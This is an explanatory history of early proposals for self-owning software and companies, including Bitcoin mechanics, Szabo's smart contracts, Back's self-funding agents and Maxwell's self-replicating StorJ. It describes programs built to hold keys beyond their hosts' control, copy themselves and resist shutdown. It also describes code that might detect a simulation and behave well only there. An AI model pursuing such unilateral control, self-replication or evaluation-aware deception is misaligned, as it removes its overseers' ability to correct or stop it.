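# Early proposals for self-owning companies and programs on blockchains

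## What it means for a program to own itself

A self-owning program is software that holds money, spends it on its own upkeep and has no owner. Between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, a small group of programmers, artists and lawyers tried to work out how to build one. They described programs that would rent their own servers, a car that would keep its own fares, companies without managers, and works of art that would pay for their own repair. The proposals multiplied after the digital currency Bitcoin launched in January 2009.

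"Owning itself" is an odd phrase, since ownership is usually a relation between a person and some other thing. A company is the easiest example to start with, because it can own things while also being owned by people.

### Who owns a bakery

When a bakery trades as a company, the company is a legal person, so the oven, the lease and the bank account are in its name, not the baker's. Directors make the large decisions, and the managers they appoint sign the payments. Shareholders hold what economists call the residual claim, the right to whatever remains after the company pays wages, suppliers and taxes. They can also vote to wind the company up, and a court can wind it up if its debts go unpaid.

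The owner of a one-woman bakery makes the decisions and takes the profit. In a large public company, shareholders keep the residual claim while other people manage, according to FindLaw's encyclopedia entry. LibreTexts' *Who Owns a Firm* treats control and the claim on earnings together as the basis of ownership in a corporation.

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who would soon co-found the Ethereum blockchain, took a more deflating view of corporations. *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (Buterin, 2013) describes a corporation as "nothing more than people and contracts all the way down." When a company owns a building, a contract reserves the building for certain purposes, under a board that the shareholders can replace. On this view, a company's property depends on people honouring contracts and courts enforcing them. A program with no people behind it needs another way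 to keep control of its money, and Bitcoin provided one.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a program stores files for a fee, and a customer, Ruth, wants to pay it 0.01 bitcoin. The program first generates a very large random number, its private key, and computes a second number from it, the public key. This computation is easy, but the system is secure only if nobody can reverse it. The program then derives an address, a short string of characters, from the public key and sends it to Ruth, without anyone registering or approving the address.

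Ruth's wallet software holds the private key to 0.05 bitcoin that a friend paid her last week. The software writes a short message, called a transaction, that names the friend's payment as its source. The transaction assigns 0.01 bitcoin to the program's address and 0.0399 back to Ruth as change, leaving 0.0001 as a fee for whoever records the payment. The software then signs the transaction with a digital signature, which is a number computed from the message and the private key. Anyone with Ruth's public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot recover the private key from them. A thief cannot reuse the signature for a different payment, because changing a single digit of the message breaks the match.

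Signatures alone don't stop Ruth from spending the same money twice. She could sign the same 0.05 bitcoin over to the program and, a second later, to her brother, and both signatures would be valid. A bank prevents this by keeping the only ledger. In *Bitcoin*, the pseudonymous Nakamoto (2008) proposed instead that many computers keep one public ledger, so that a payee can see whether an earlier payment used the same coins. This record of transactions is called the blockchain, and so many computers keep it under common rules that no single operator can rewrite it.

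Ruth's software broadcasts her transaction to these computers, the nodes. Each node checks the signature and checks that nobody has already spent the coins. Some nodes, the miners, gather new transactions into a block and race to complete it. A miner tries one filler number after another until the block's hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of its contents, begins with a required number of zeros. Finding such a number takes a vast amount of trial and error, but checking it takes a single calculation, which is why the method is called proof of work. The software adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. The winner broadcasts the block and collects some newly created coins along with Ruth's fee. Other nodes check the block and accept it by starting work on the next one, which contains the hash of this one. To erase Ruth's payment, someone would have to redo the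 work for its block and every later one while the rest of the network kept adding more.

Once a few blocks have been added after the payment, the program puts Ruth's file online. It now owns 0.01 bitcoin, but only in a limited sense. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines owning a bitcoin as simply being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. To spend the money, the program signs a new message with its private key. Anyone else who learned the key could also spend the money, because nodes can check a signature but not who made it.

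### Majority control and false identities

When two versions of the blockchain conflict, nodes follow the one that took the most computing work to produce. In a 51% attack, a miner with more than half of the network's computing power buys something, takes delivery, and then publishes a longer chain that omits the payment. If honest miners find the next block with probability *p* and the attacker with probability *q*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability $(q/p)^z$ when *q* is smaller than *p*, and is certain to catch up otherwise. Nakamoto calculated that, to keep the risk of a reversal below one in a thousand, a payee should wait for 5 blocks against an attacker with 10 per cent of the computing power, 24 against one with 30 per cent, and 340 against one with 45 per cent. A miner with a majority can reverse its own recent payments and keep the storage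 program's payments out of new blocks for as long as it stays ahead, but it cannot empty the program's wallet because it cannot forge signatures.

A Sybil attack needs no such computing power if the network gives each participant one vote. The attacker can win by making one computer pose as a thousand participants. The Microsoft researcher Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible, except under assumptions that no large network meets. For instance, all participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to check everyone else at the same moment. Bitcoin does not refute this result, because it counts work rather than participants. Nakamoto called this "essentially one-CPU-one-vote", and it means that inventing participants gives an attacker no extra influence.

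### Bank accounts need a person

Apart from the signatures, Ruth could have paid the storage program through a bank if the program had an account, but it could not have opened one. The current US rule, *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, requires a bank to obtain a name, an address and an identification number before it opens an account, as well as a date of birth if the customer is an individual. A company may show its articles of incorporation or a business licence instead of a passport.

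A program has no such papers, and it does not fit the definition of a customer either. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions*, a customer is a person who opens an account, or an individual who opens one on behalf of somebody without legal capacity, such as a minor, or of a body that is not a legal person, such as a civic club. The eCFR's definition of "person" includes corporations, partnerships, trusts and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities", but not a program that no law recognises. A programmer can open an account and let software operate it, but the programmer is then the customer. The Treasury rules had the same definition of a customer, under an older section number, before Bitcoin existed, so it was not a reaction to cryptocurrency.

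Nobody has to fill in a form to receive bitcoin. *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008), the mailing-list message that announced the design, lists among its main properties that it has no mint or other trusted party and that participants can be anonymous. The white paper discusses merchants and buyers, not ownerless software. But Bitcoin's nodes have no way to identify who holds a key, or whether the holder is human. Buterin and others built on that gap, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) still relies on it, arguing that blockchains are the natural money of AI agents because an agent has no legal status or government identification, yet can generate a pair of keys and start trading at once.

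The argument holds for bitcoin but is weaker for some other blockchain assets. Allen and colleagues point out that Circle and Tether, which issue tokens pegged to the US dollar, can freeze those tokens and do so when sanctions require it. The issuer could therefore freeze the savings of a program that held such tokens, even though the program had no banker.

### Three tests of self-ownership

The idea of a program that owns itself involves three tests, and a program may pass one and fail another. It passes the key test if nobody else can use the keys that control its money, the profit test if nobody else has a claim on what it earns, and the title test if nobody else holds legal title to it.

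Nick Szabo made the vending machine his standard example of a contract that carries itself out, because it takes coins, checks them and hands over a can with no one around. It fails all three tests, since its operator has a key to the coin box, keeps the takings and holds title to the machine. If the coin box were replaced with a bitcoin wallet whose private key no human had ever seen, the machine would pass the key test, but its legal position would not change. The operator would still have title, could still sell the machine for scrap, and would presumably still claim the takings, though with no means of reaching them.

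The bakery company is a less clear case. It owns its assets, so no shareholder may take the oven home. But the shareholders own the company itself and can sell it whole, so it fails the title test. It fails the profit test because the shares entitle their holders to its profits, and the key test because its managers can pay money out of its account. Some of the managerless companies that programmers proposed in 2013 would also have paid dividends to shareholders, so they would have failed the profit test by design.

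Charitable foundations come closest to passing on legal grounds. Foundations that own businesses are common in Denmark. According to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), such a foundation has no owners or members and is sometimes called a "self-owning institution". The founder gives the assets away permanently, and the foundation may earn profits but may distribute them only for charity. The Copenhagen Business School page on the subject links the permanence of the gift to the foundation's legal personality, which keeps its affairs separate from the founder's. A foundation of this kind passes the title test and, apart from its charitable giving, the profit test. It fails the key test because people sit on its board and authorize its payments. The law therefore already allows property without an owner, provided people manage it.

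The storage program, by contrast, might keep its key secret from everyone and still have no standing in any court. It is unsettled whether title to the program belongs to its author, the owner of the server or nobody. The early writers mostly hoped to avoid this question, reasoning that it matters less who is entitled to the money if only the program can spend it. Under that reasoning, self-ownership depends almost entirely on the key test.

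### The owner of the computer

A program needs a computer to run on, and somebody owns that computer. Buterin asked what would stop the owner from shutting the program down or changing its code to send himself all the money. Every design for a self-owning program has to address this host problem.

The host's least noticeable option is to copy the program's private key. The storage program must have the key in the machine's memory to sign a payment, and whoever administers an ordinary server can read that memory. The program keeps serving customers as usual until the host uses the copy to move the coins, in a transaction that every node will accept as valid and nobody can reverse. The host can instead edit the few lines of code that decide where the fees go, or switch the machine off. If the machine is switched off and no copy of the key survives, the coins stay on the blockchain and nobody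 can ever spend them.

The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* page, which describes programs that buy their own server time, concedes that a host may do worse in the long term by stealing from these programs than by sharing their revenue. But it is quick and easy to post bogus offers of hosting and wait for programs to send money. Unlike a person cheated in this way, a simple program of the kind the page describes cannot sue or warn others.

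Running copies of a program on many machines makes it harder to shut down but makes its key easier to steal, since every copy that includes the key gives one more administrator the chance to take it. Bitcoin's own ledger doesn't have this problem because it contains no secrets, so every node can see all the data and repeat all the checks. A program with a wallet has a secret key that, as Buterin put it, should be available in its entirety to no one, yet the program must be able to sign with it. Dividing the key among a thousand computers would achieve that only if the computers had different owners. Douceur's result implies that a program looking for hosts on an open network cannot be sure they do, because one owner can pose as many.

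More capable software does not remove the difficulty. Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy that are often confused in discussions of AI agents with wallets: the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, and resistance to tampering and shutdown. Current agents have a good deal of the former. They argue that a wallet adds to neither, because the operator can still turn off the servers. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a human for approval each time, but a bank's software interface could do that too. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which is about agents that act for a client, treats a bare private key as a defect because whoever holds it has unilateral control. It recommends wallets with spending caps, approved counterparties and emergency revocation. The people who wanted programs without owners sought exactly that unilateral control, provided that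 only the program had it. From 2011 onward, they proposed hiding the key from the host inside a tamper-resistant chip, splitting it among many machines, or moving the program itself onto a blockchain.

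## Self-enforcing contracts and paying programs, 1988 to 1998

People were writing about programs that pay for their own computing resources two decades before Bitcoin. Mark Miller, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT, came to the idea through the engineering problem of sharing out memory and processor time on large computer networks. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed letting programs buy and sell these resources among themselves. They called such a system agoric, after the agora, the Greek meeting and market place.

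### Programs that pay rent

The traders in an agoric system are "objects". An object may be a few lines of code or a whole database, as long as no other object can read or alter its contents. Objects interact only by sending messages, and Miller and Drexler added money to the messages. The owner of a machine charges each object for the memory and processor time it uses. The object passes the cost on to whichever object or person requested its services, perhaps adding a royalty for its author. The person at the end of the chain pays for everything. If that person also owns the machine, the money returns to them, and the bookkeeping produces only a set of prices.

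Miller and Drexler wanted prices to allocate computing resources. A familiar way of scheduling a processor gives every running program an equal turn, so a program can get more than its share by starting copies of itself. They expected this to lead to overuse, as often happens with common land. They thought cleverer central rules would not help much in a large network, because knowledge of which tasks are urgent is spread across thousands of programmers, and no scheduler can collect it all. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made the same argument about human economies. With prices, an object only has to check that it sells its output for more than its inputs cost.

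In one of their examples, an object that has calculated an answer can either keep it in memory and pay rent, or discard it and pay for processor time to recalculate it on request. If storage costs $s$ an hour, each recalculation costs $c$, and $r$ requests arrive an hour, the object should keep the answer whenever $s < rc$. With storage at 2 cents an hour and recalculation at half a cent, keeping an answer is cheaper if customers request it more than four times an hour. If other programs crowd the memory and the rent doubles, the threshold rises to eight. The object then deletes its less popular answers and frees memory in response to the rent alone.

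Prices can also allocate computers better than a ranking by importance. Suppose a network has two computers, and the faster one has a special processor that a fluid simulation badly needs. A theorem-proving program would run only somewhat faster on that machine, but a scheduler would still assign it there if it had the higher priority. In a market, the simulation bids almost nothing for the slow machine, so the theorem prover can buy time on it cheaply and leave the fast one to the simulation.

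Miller and Drexler admitted that the analogy with human markets did not settle whether simple programs could trade sensibly, so they cited experiments. In laboratory auctions, people who could only bid for abstract tokens, without knowing what the tokens were worth to anyone else, quickly arrived at the prices that economic theory considers best. The researcher Spencer Star had run similar auctions among programs with simple decision rules and got comparable efficiency. These results are decent evidence that a simple program can find a price, but weaker evidence for a whole economy of programs, which nobody had built. Miller and Drexler conceded that for small objects the overhead of keeping accounts would outweigh the gains, and they expected such objects to form groups resembling firms.

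An object in this market pays for its memory with retainers it receives from other objects for staying available. If none will pay, the system evicts it and reuses the space. Miller and Drexler imagined that a rich object could detect a shortage of hardware, lease a room and buy machines to put in it as an investment. Objects able to judge the results could hire people for problems that need human insight. They thought none of this required artificial intelligence.

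People still owned the machines, the objects' authors collected royalties, and users' money kept the system going. Miller and Drexler let programs make decisions because they expected useful results, and they saw "no moral argument" for the freedom of simple programs.

A companion paper, Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), came closer to the idea of programs owning property. In human business, the money from a good idea goes to the people who use it, so the idea cannot use that money to rent more brain space. In what Miller and Drexler called a direct market, a successful strategy written as software could buy more processing power and copy itself, with small variations. One difference they listed between this market and human society was that the things that replicate own resources directly.

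Miller and Drexler also insisted on money that no program could create for itself, to prevent a kind of cheating seen in Douglas Lenat's EURISKO. That program evolved its own rules of thumb and gave computing time to the rules that other rules rated as interesting. One rule reached the top rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated highly. If rules had to pay for computing time in a conserved currency, such a rule, or a ring of rules that rated each other highly, would run out of money unless a buyer outside the ring bought something from it. Miller and Drexler thought fraud, monopoly and slumps might still occur in a market of programs, and they proposed to build one to find out.

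### Contracts with locks in them

The computer scientist Nick Szabo knew of the agoric work but started from contracts. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1994) defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". A protocol here is a fixed pattern of messages between computers. He listed card terminals in shops and the agoric allocation of network bandwidth among the crude smart contracts that already existed.

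Szabo rewrote the essay in 1996 under the same title, *Smart Contracts*, and placed more emphasis on the agreement. He now defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols through which the parties keep them. He called these contracts smart because they could do more than paper ones, and added, "No use of artificial intelligence is implied." Buterin later applied the term to programs that hold and move assets on a blockchain.

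Szabo specified that the till of his vending machine should hold less than it would cost a thief to break in, a condition that matters for any unattended machine with money in it. If forcing the lock takes $80 worth of tools, time and risk, the operator should collect the coins before they reach $80. The lock can then be fairly ordinary, which is why vending machines are profitable in so many places.

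This condition is harder to meet for a program without an owner. No one collects its earnings, so unless it spends the money or pays it out, its savings grow until its key is worth stealing. Szabo did not need to consider this case because his machines all had operators.

Szabo drew his design aims from common law, economics and business practice. Suppose Ruth, the customer from the storage example, borrows from a bank to buy a car. Observability means that she and the bank can each see whether the other is keeping to the contract, for instance whether an instalment has arrived. Verifiability means that either can prove to an arbitrator whether the contract has been kept. Privity, a term from contract law, means that outsiders can learn about the loan or influence it only as far as the contract requires, which protects it from eavesdroppers as well as thieves. Szabo's remaining aim was for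 contracts to be enforceable but need as little enforcement as possible.

Verifiability conflicts with privity because an arbitrator must see some of the contract to settle a dispute. A common compromise is to reveal the details only if a dispute arises. Observability is also difficult because software can hide what it does from the people it affects, which Szabo called "smart fine print". His example was shop terminals, which did not show customers whether the shop was linking their names to their purchases. The cashiers didn't know either.

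Szabo also distinguished reactive security, which responds to a breach, from proactive security, which makes a breach harder to commit. Courts, police and video cameras that record evidence are reactive, while a combination lock on a room full of trade secrets is proactive. Szabo wanted contracts to rely more on proactive security and less on courts, particularly in trade between countries, where legal differences cost small firms the most. He did not expect reactive security to disappear. A program without standing in court, however, would have to rely on proactive security alone.

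### The car loan

Szabo's 1994 essay already contained most of his car example. *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1997) presents it as a series of refinements, which are easiest to follow with Ruth as the buyer.

The design starts with a lock that keeps the car from running until the car and its owner complete a challenge-and-response exchange. In a simple version, the car's computer sends a new random number, Ruth's electronic key calculates a reply from that number and a secret, and the engine starts only if the reply is correct. A thief can't reuse a recorded reply, because the number changes each time. To guard against hot-wiring, Szabo suggested in 1996 that some data the engine needs to run, such as its firing sequence, should be stored in a device that detects tampering.

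This lock would also stop the bank from repossessing the car if Ruth stopped paying, so Szabo added a back door for the creditor. But the bank could then take the car even when her payments were up to date. In the next version, the back door opens only after she has failed to pay for a certain period, such as thirty days. The final electronic payment switches it off permanently, so that no dormant back door remains once she has repaid the loan.

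Szabo called this a smart lien. A lien is a creditor's claim on property until the debtor pays, and he described it as a practical way for an owner and a lienholder to share the property. He thought the smart version might be much cheaper than a repo man. Changing the last step turns the contract into a lease, in which the final payment shuts out the driver instead of the creditor.

Szabo saw that a program carrying out these terms exactly might do harm. He wrote that it would be "rude" to disable the car while it is doing 75 mph down the freeway, and he also wanted exceptions for hardship. A speed sensor can detect that the car is moving, but hardship is much harder to establish. A bank manager may give Ruth another month because she is in hospital, but for a program to do the same, somebody must define hardship beforehand and somebody must report that it has happened. Szabo gave no rule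 for either. The lock also needs confirmation that Ruth has paid. In Szabo's account a bank clears digital cash, so the lock might have to rely on the same bank that wants the car back.

The car always has an owner. Szabo called such objects smart property, and their software was meant to give the keys to the party who "rightfully owns" the object under the contract. Ruth owns the car subject to the bank's lien and later owns it outright, while under a lease the leasing company owns it throughout. The software controls who may drive but has no claim to the car. In 2013, the programmer Mike Hearn proposed removing the human owner from this arrangement.

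### Agents that fund their own distribution

On 12 January 1998 Adam Back sent a short message from a University of Exeter address to two mailing lists. One was for cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography and ran remailers, which forward email after removing the sender's name. The other was about "eternity" servers, which would keep documents available even if somebody powerful wanted them removed. Services like remailers and eternity servers are vulnerable because the police can pressure the people who run them.

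In *autonomous agents*, Back (1998) suggested turning such services into programs that spread across the internet and pay for the computing resources they use. This would first require a market in computing, with prices for an hour of processor time, for network traffic and for a megabyte of storage over a year. The programs would use Java, which runs on many kinds of machine. People could then release whatever they liked, as long as they were paying. An eternity server in this market becomes a collection of agents that "must fund their own distribution". The agents could send any surplus back to their creators or spend it on spreading further. Back thought that somebody with a good application and the right rules for buying and selling might even get rich.

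Suppose a storage agent takes in $12 a month and pays $10 for hosting. If its creator collects the $2 profit, the agent doesn't grow. If the agent keeps the profit, after five months it can pay the first month's hosting for a second copy. If every copy does equally well, there are four after ten months and eight after fifteen. The growth stops when customers run out or a cheaper rival eliminates the profit.

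An agent that spends its whole surplus on copies of itself nearly passes the profit test, because nobody collects what it earns. Back did not discuss legal title or explain how an agent would keep its money safe from the machines it ran on.

Back worried mostly about the hosts, and asked whether anyone would let such a bot loose on their own system. Java normally allowed a downloaded program to contact only the machine that had supplied it. A useful agent would have to contact others, so hosts would need to relax that rule. An agent could then pay legitimately for its computing time while it broke into a series of machines and sent the documents it found to its operator through a remailer. Back expected that a well-funded attacker could cause a lot of trouble.

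Back was more hopeful than worried about liability. He thought that if nobody expects hosts to inspect every program they run, the person behind an eternity server can spread the risk among them. He also liked that the same market would serve film rendering, scientific computing and ordinary web hosting, because wide, lawful use would help protect the system from attack. The legal strategy is ingenious, but it depends on courts excusing hosts who chose not to look, and Back offered no argument that they would.

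### Earlier candidates

Back's message is arguably the earliest clear description of a self-funding program, but the mechanism is a decade older. The programs in Miller and Drexler's direct market already own resources, buy processing power with their earnings and copy themselves. Miller and Drexler were interested in how a population of programs might improve. Human customers would guide that improvement by paying for what they found useful, and a new program's creator, whether a person or another program, would take a share of its income. Back described a service running on strangers' computers, whose creator might never see the profits. Miller and Drexler should get credit for the economics, but Back's post is the better starting point for the history of programs without owners, because he saw that the profits need not go to anyone.

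Some posts to the cypherpunk list in 1994 proposed partly similar ideas. In May, an anonymous member posted *Automatic Magic Money Client* (1994), which called for software to handle an experimental digital currency automatically, because many uses of digital cash would be "entirely net-based and automated". Two months later, Tim May, formerly of Intel, posted *Agorics, Digital Cash, and Protocol Ecologies* (1994). He quoted another member's remark that agents would need robust digital cash to do business "without bothering their owners". He also described the Digital Silk Road, Norm Hardy and Dean Tribble's scheme for paying fractions of a cent without contacting a bank each time, and announced that Mark Miller would speak on agorics at the next meeting. May's own project was a "protocol ecology" in which software agents would combine cryptographic methods and evolve new ones. He had explained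 it at a gathering in Palo Alto that Szabo attended.

By the summer of 1994, the same few people were discussing agents, tiny payments and markets for computing. The agents in May's post still have owners, who prefer not to be bothered, and he did not suggest that an agent might keep what it earned. Back did not present his own idea as a breakthrough. He mentioned that he had thought of charging for the use of a shared program-running system a few years before, and that another list member's design also used markets for resources. His message is number 93,069 in an MIT archive of the cypherpunk list, which may well contain an earlier statement of the idea.

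### The bank and the host

In the 1990s, a program could hold money only by relying on an issuer. Miller and Drexler had explained the difficulty in 1988. Within one machine, the system can keep everyone's accounts, but they knew of no secure way to pass currency between machines that distrust each other without a third machine, trusted by both, acting as a bank.

Digital cash still needed a bank, because a coin was essentially a large number signed by its issuer, and anyone can copy a number. In the "online" form of digital cash, the recipient of a coin sends it to the issuer, which checks that nobody has redeemed it before and issues a new one in exchange. In *Magic Money Digicash System*, Pr0duct Cypher (1994) announced a version of this that worked by email.

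A program might have held this money without giving anybody a name. A blind signature lets an issuer sign a coin without seeing its number, so the issuer cannot later tell whose coin has come back. But the program would have lost all its money if the issuer shut down or stopped honouring the coins, and the coins first needed to acquire value. Three Magic Money servers were running by May 1994, and according to the anonymous post, several people were "attempting to give value" to the currency.

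Programs also lacked a safe place to run. Java's restrictions protected a host from a visiting program, but nothing in Back's market protected the program from its host. An agent that carries digital cash from machine to machine can lose it to any of them, a danger cryptographers called "pick-pocketing". In *X-Cash* (1998), Markus Jakobsson of Bell Labs and Ari Juels of RSA Laboratories avoided this by sending the agent out with a signed offer and no cash.

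In their scheme, Alice's bank first issues a certificate that her signature is good for payment. Alice writes a small program that takes a bid and returns either what she will give for it or a refusal. She signs the program and sends it across the network with the certificate. For example, the program might offer a dollar for every five French francs, up to 500 francs. Bob, who has francs to sell, runs it on his own machine to see what he would get. He then signs a bid and sends it with the offer to Alice's bank. The bank checks the signatures, runs the program on Bob's bid, confirms that both sides have the funds and carries out the exchange with Bob's bank. A host that copies the offer gains very little, because it can only accept the offer on Alice's terms.

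This works because Alice keeps her secret key at home, but a program that owned itself would have no such place to keep a key. The scheme also relies on banks that act honestly for their customers and trust one another.

Miller and Drexler had proposed changing the host instead. To stop people copying software without paying, they designed an "opaque box", a computer that holds a private key in memory and immediately erases that memory if its sensors detect an attempt to open it. Programs are sent to the box encrypted, and it decrypts them only inside. A box that hides a program's code from the machine's owner could also hide the program's wallet. However, the private key belongs to the manufacturer, so a program inside would depend on the manufacturer's honesty. The box also contains branches of outside banks to handle royalties.

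Szabo knew of no completely satisfactory way to protect keys on a networked computer. For busy central sites, he recommended keeping them on a hardware board that outsiders cannot read. He also described secret sharing, which splits a key into $N$ parts so that any $M$ of them can rebuild it and fewer than $M$ reveal nothing. He meant this for people and institutions with joint control of an asset, such as a borrower and a lender. A program could also spread the parts of its key among many hosts. If it rebuilt the key on one machine to sign a payment, the owner of that machine could copy the key. Threshold signatures, which cryptographers had worked out by the early 1990s, avoid this by letting $M$ holders sign jointly without assembling the key. The program could still lose its money if the owners of $M$ hosts conspired, or if one owner controlled $M$ hosts.

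## Programs that earn bitcoin and rent their own servers, 2011 to 2013

Bitcoin let programs use money without a bank, and by 2011 some hosting companies had begun to accept it. That year a user called julz started a forum thread about programs that would support themselves with bitcoin. The Bitcoin Wiki credits julz with the first description of agents that use the currency. In the thread, Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, worked through the example of a file-storage site that pays its own hosting bill. In 1998 Back had wanted agents to pay their way, but his idea depended on somebody first building a market in computing. By the time Maxwell wrote, companies already sold server time through software interfaces.

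### A website with its own wallet

*StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) describes a simple file-sharing service. Before uploading a file, a user sends the site enough bitcoin for at least 24 hours of storage and one download. The site then deducts from this balance for each day of storage and each byte that people download. Downloads stop when the balance drops below zero, and the site deletes the file if the balance stays negative for too long. Anyone can top up the balance, so other people can keep the file online after the uploader loses interest. Maxwell chose this business because he thought a well-built file-sharing site would need no maintenance and would always find customers.

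The site, which he called StorJ (pronounced "storage"), could buy other things in the same way. It could trade bitcoin for Namecoin, a related currency that people use to register internet names. It could also order a new page design through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small jobs. To choose between the old and new designs, it could show each to some visitors and keep whichever brought in more business (an A/B test). Advertising was harder to buy in 2011 because few advertising networks took bitcoin.

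A site with savings can rent a second server from another company and install a copy of itself there. Suppose the site, like the storage agent of 1998, takes in 12 coins a month and pays 10 for hosting, but a copy now costs 15 to start. The wait for a copy is then 7.5 months. If competition cuts revenue to 10.5, the surplus shrinks from 2 coins to half a coin and the wait grows to 30 months. With revenue $R$, a hosting bill $H$ and a start-up cost $K$, the wait in months is

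$$T = \frac{K}{R - H}.$$

Because the margin is thin, losing an eighth of the revenue quadruples the time before a copy can reproduce. A cheaper server shortens it. At the lower revenue, a copy that pays 8 coins a month for hosting has 2.5 left and can reproduce every 6 months, five times as often as one that pays 10. Maxwell expected each copy to set its prices from its own operating costs, so copies on cheap servers would undercut the others and spread.

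If revenue fell to 9.5 coins a month, the site would lose half a coin each month, and savings of 6 coins would last a year. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, the hosting company would then delete the account and the program with it.

### How a copy grows up

Maxwell admitted that StorJ could not find new hosts by itself, for "lack of sufficiently powerful AI". Every hosting company had its own sign-up page, prices and commands, and no program in 2011 could read an unfamiliar website and work out how to rent a server there. So when StorJ was ready to copy itself, it would invite people to sell it a script containing everything the copy needed to install itself on a new host and keep operating there.

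StorJ had no way to distinguish good scripts from bad ones either, so whoever submitted a script had to back it with money. Suppose Tom submits a script for a host StorJ has never used, along with 20 coins. Starting a copy of StorJ there costs 15 coins, which leaves 5. The existing site, which Maxwell called the parent, pays the host the minimum needed to begin and runs a series of tests on the copy, its child.

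If the child passes, the parent starts sending it customers. At first the parent relays their traffic through its own server to monitor the child, and later it sends them directly to the child. The child pays the parent a share of its profits. If the payments stop or customers complain, the parent uses its access to shut the child down and keeps the funds. Once the child has worked properly for long enough, the parent returns Tom's investment with interest, takes something for itself and gives up its access. From then on the child controls itself, and Maxwell called it "a full adult".

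Tom could have started his own file-sharing site, but he would have had to find customers and run it. Here the parent supplies the customers and Tom only has to wait for repayment. If the 15 coins come from a child's surplus of 2 a month, that takes at least 7.5 months, as long as the parent would have needed to save the money itself. With outside investors, the parent can start several children at once, but each child still has to earn back its cost.

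Tom's stake works as a bond. If he secretly owns the new host, he gets 10 of his 20 coins back as the first month's hosting fee, but he forfeits the other 10 if the parent detects cheating. He loses money by cheating unless he can take more than 10 coins before customers complain, and the parent can prevent that by sending the new host only a few customers in the early weeks.

The bond gives no protection after the child's release, because Tom has his money back by then. A patient thief could run an honest server for a year, collect the repayment with interest, and then copy the adult's private key. Maxwell saw the same danger if a hosting company changed its interface and StorJ could no longer use it. The site would then have to move with its wallet, and he advised moving only to hosts where earlier children had survived for a long time. He also suggested splitting the site among several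 hosts, or keeping dormant backups that would start only if the original failed. A good record is some evidence that a host is honest, but it is weaker evidence when the wallet is larger.

### Buying work from strangers

The Bitcoin Wiki page on agents recommends arrangements in which neither side has to trust the other with much, because a program that is cheated has no recourse.

The agent pays for server time in very small steps. It signs a payment to the host, but neither side broadcasts it. Every minute, the agent signs a replacement for a slightly larger sum, and the host broadcasts only the last version. If the server goes down, the agent stops signing and loses a minute's rent. The page suggests that each new server account should contain a small file in a standard format with the host's bitcoin address and prices, so that even a crude program could read them.

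Redesigning a web page takes a person days of work, and she will want some assurance of payment before she starts. The Bitcoin Wiki proposes a dispute mediator, an outsider who decides whether the coins go to her. The agent shows the new design to 10 per cent of its users, and the mediator releases the money only if they are more likely than the others to upload or download files. Alternatively, several mediators can decide by quorum. The measure has to be hard to fake, and a designer can visit the page many times under different names. The agent would therefore do better to count paid uploads, since she would have to pay the agent for every false one.

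New code is the agent's most dangerous purchase because a few lines could empty its wallet. The page's first defence is a sandbox, which gives code access only to what it needs. A module that displays pictures in the browser, for example, does not need private keys. But sandboxed code cannot improve the parts of the agent that handle money, so the page also proposes review by customers. If enough long-term customers review the code and sign it, the agent runs it outside the sandbox and allows it to change anything.

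Long-term customers have a reason to want the service to survive, and some of them can read code. But relying on them exposes the agent to a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many customers. If the agent asks for 20 signatures from accounts at least a year old, and storing a tiny file for a year costs 0.05 coins, an attacker can get all 20 for one coin. The defence fails once the wallet holds much more than one coin, unless the agent also gives more weight to customers who have spent more.

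Maxwell also considered purchased code. When StorJ starts a child, it may accept a new version of the whole application along with the script for the new host. It can first run that version in a simulation, and the design can make some parts, such as the accounting, unchangeable to make theft harder. He worried that the new code might detect the simulation and behave well only there. A thief could also write a module that starts stealing only when the wallet reaches 50 coins, which no test with a smaller balance would reveal.

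Maxwell's answer was to limit the damage. He called children with altered code "mutants", and a parent could be slower to send customers to a mutant than to an exact clone. If the mutant cheats, the parent loses little, since the investor paid for it. Mutants that earn more would reproduce more, so StorJ could improve over generations even though no copy can improve itself. The mutant's customers bear more of the risk than the parent does, which Maxwell did not address.

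He concluded that StorJ would be "the first digital lifeform deserving of the name". The Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik reprinted the essay on his blog in January 2013. His introduction to *StorJ, and Bitcoin autonomous agents* (Garzik, 2013) called the design theoretically possible and compared it to the ideas in *Daemon*, a novel about a program that keeps acting in the world after its author's death.

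### Sealing the key in a chip

None of these precautions stops a host from reading the wallet's private key out of the server's memory. To prevent this, the Bitcoin Wiki proposes trusted hardware, a chip that keeps secrets from the computer's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Many laptops and servers of the time already contained such a chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The Flicker research project had shown how to use a TPM with features of Intel and AMD processors to run a short piece of code isolated from everything else on the machine.

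A new child would start on such a machine without a wallet:

1. The parent copies the child's code to the rented server.
2. The processor suspends the operating system and hands control to a small, isolated part of that code.
3. The isolated code generates a private key and seals it. Sealing encrypts the key so that the chip will decrypt it only when the same code is in control again. The host's disk then holds scrambled data that the host cannot read.
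4. The chip signs a statement that this code, and nothing else, controlled the processor when the key for a given bitcoin address came into being. This is remote attestation.
5. The parent checks the statement and sends the child its first coins, knowing that the address does not belong to an impostor.

Say Ruth then pays for an upload. The host passes her payment to the isolated code, along with a short proof that the payment is in the blockchain. The proof prevents the host from inventing customers to inflate its bill. The code updates its books. When the host sends an invoice, the code compares it with the books, signs a payment with the wallet's key, which the host never sees, and returns the payment to the host to broadcast.

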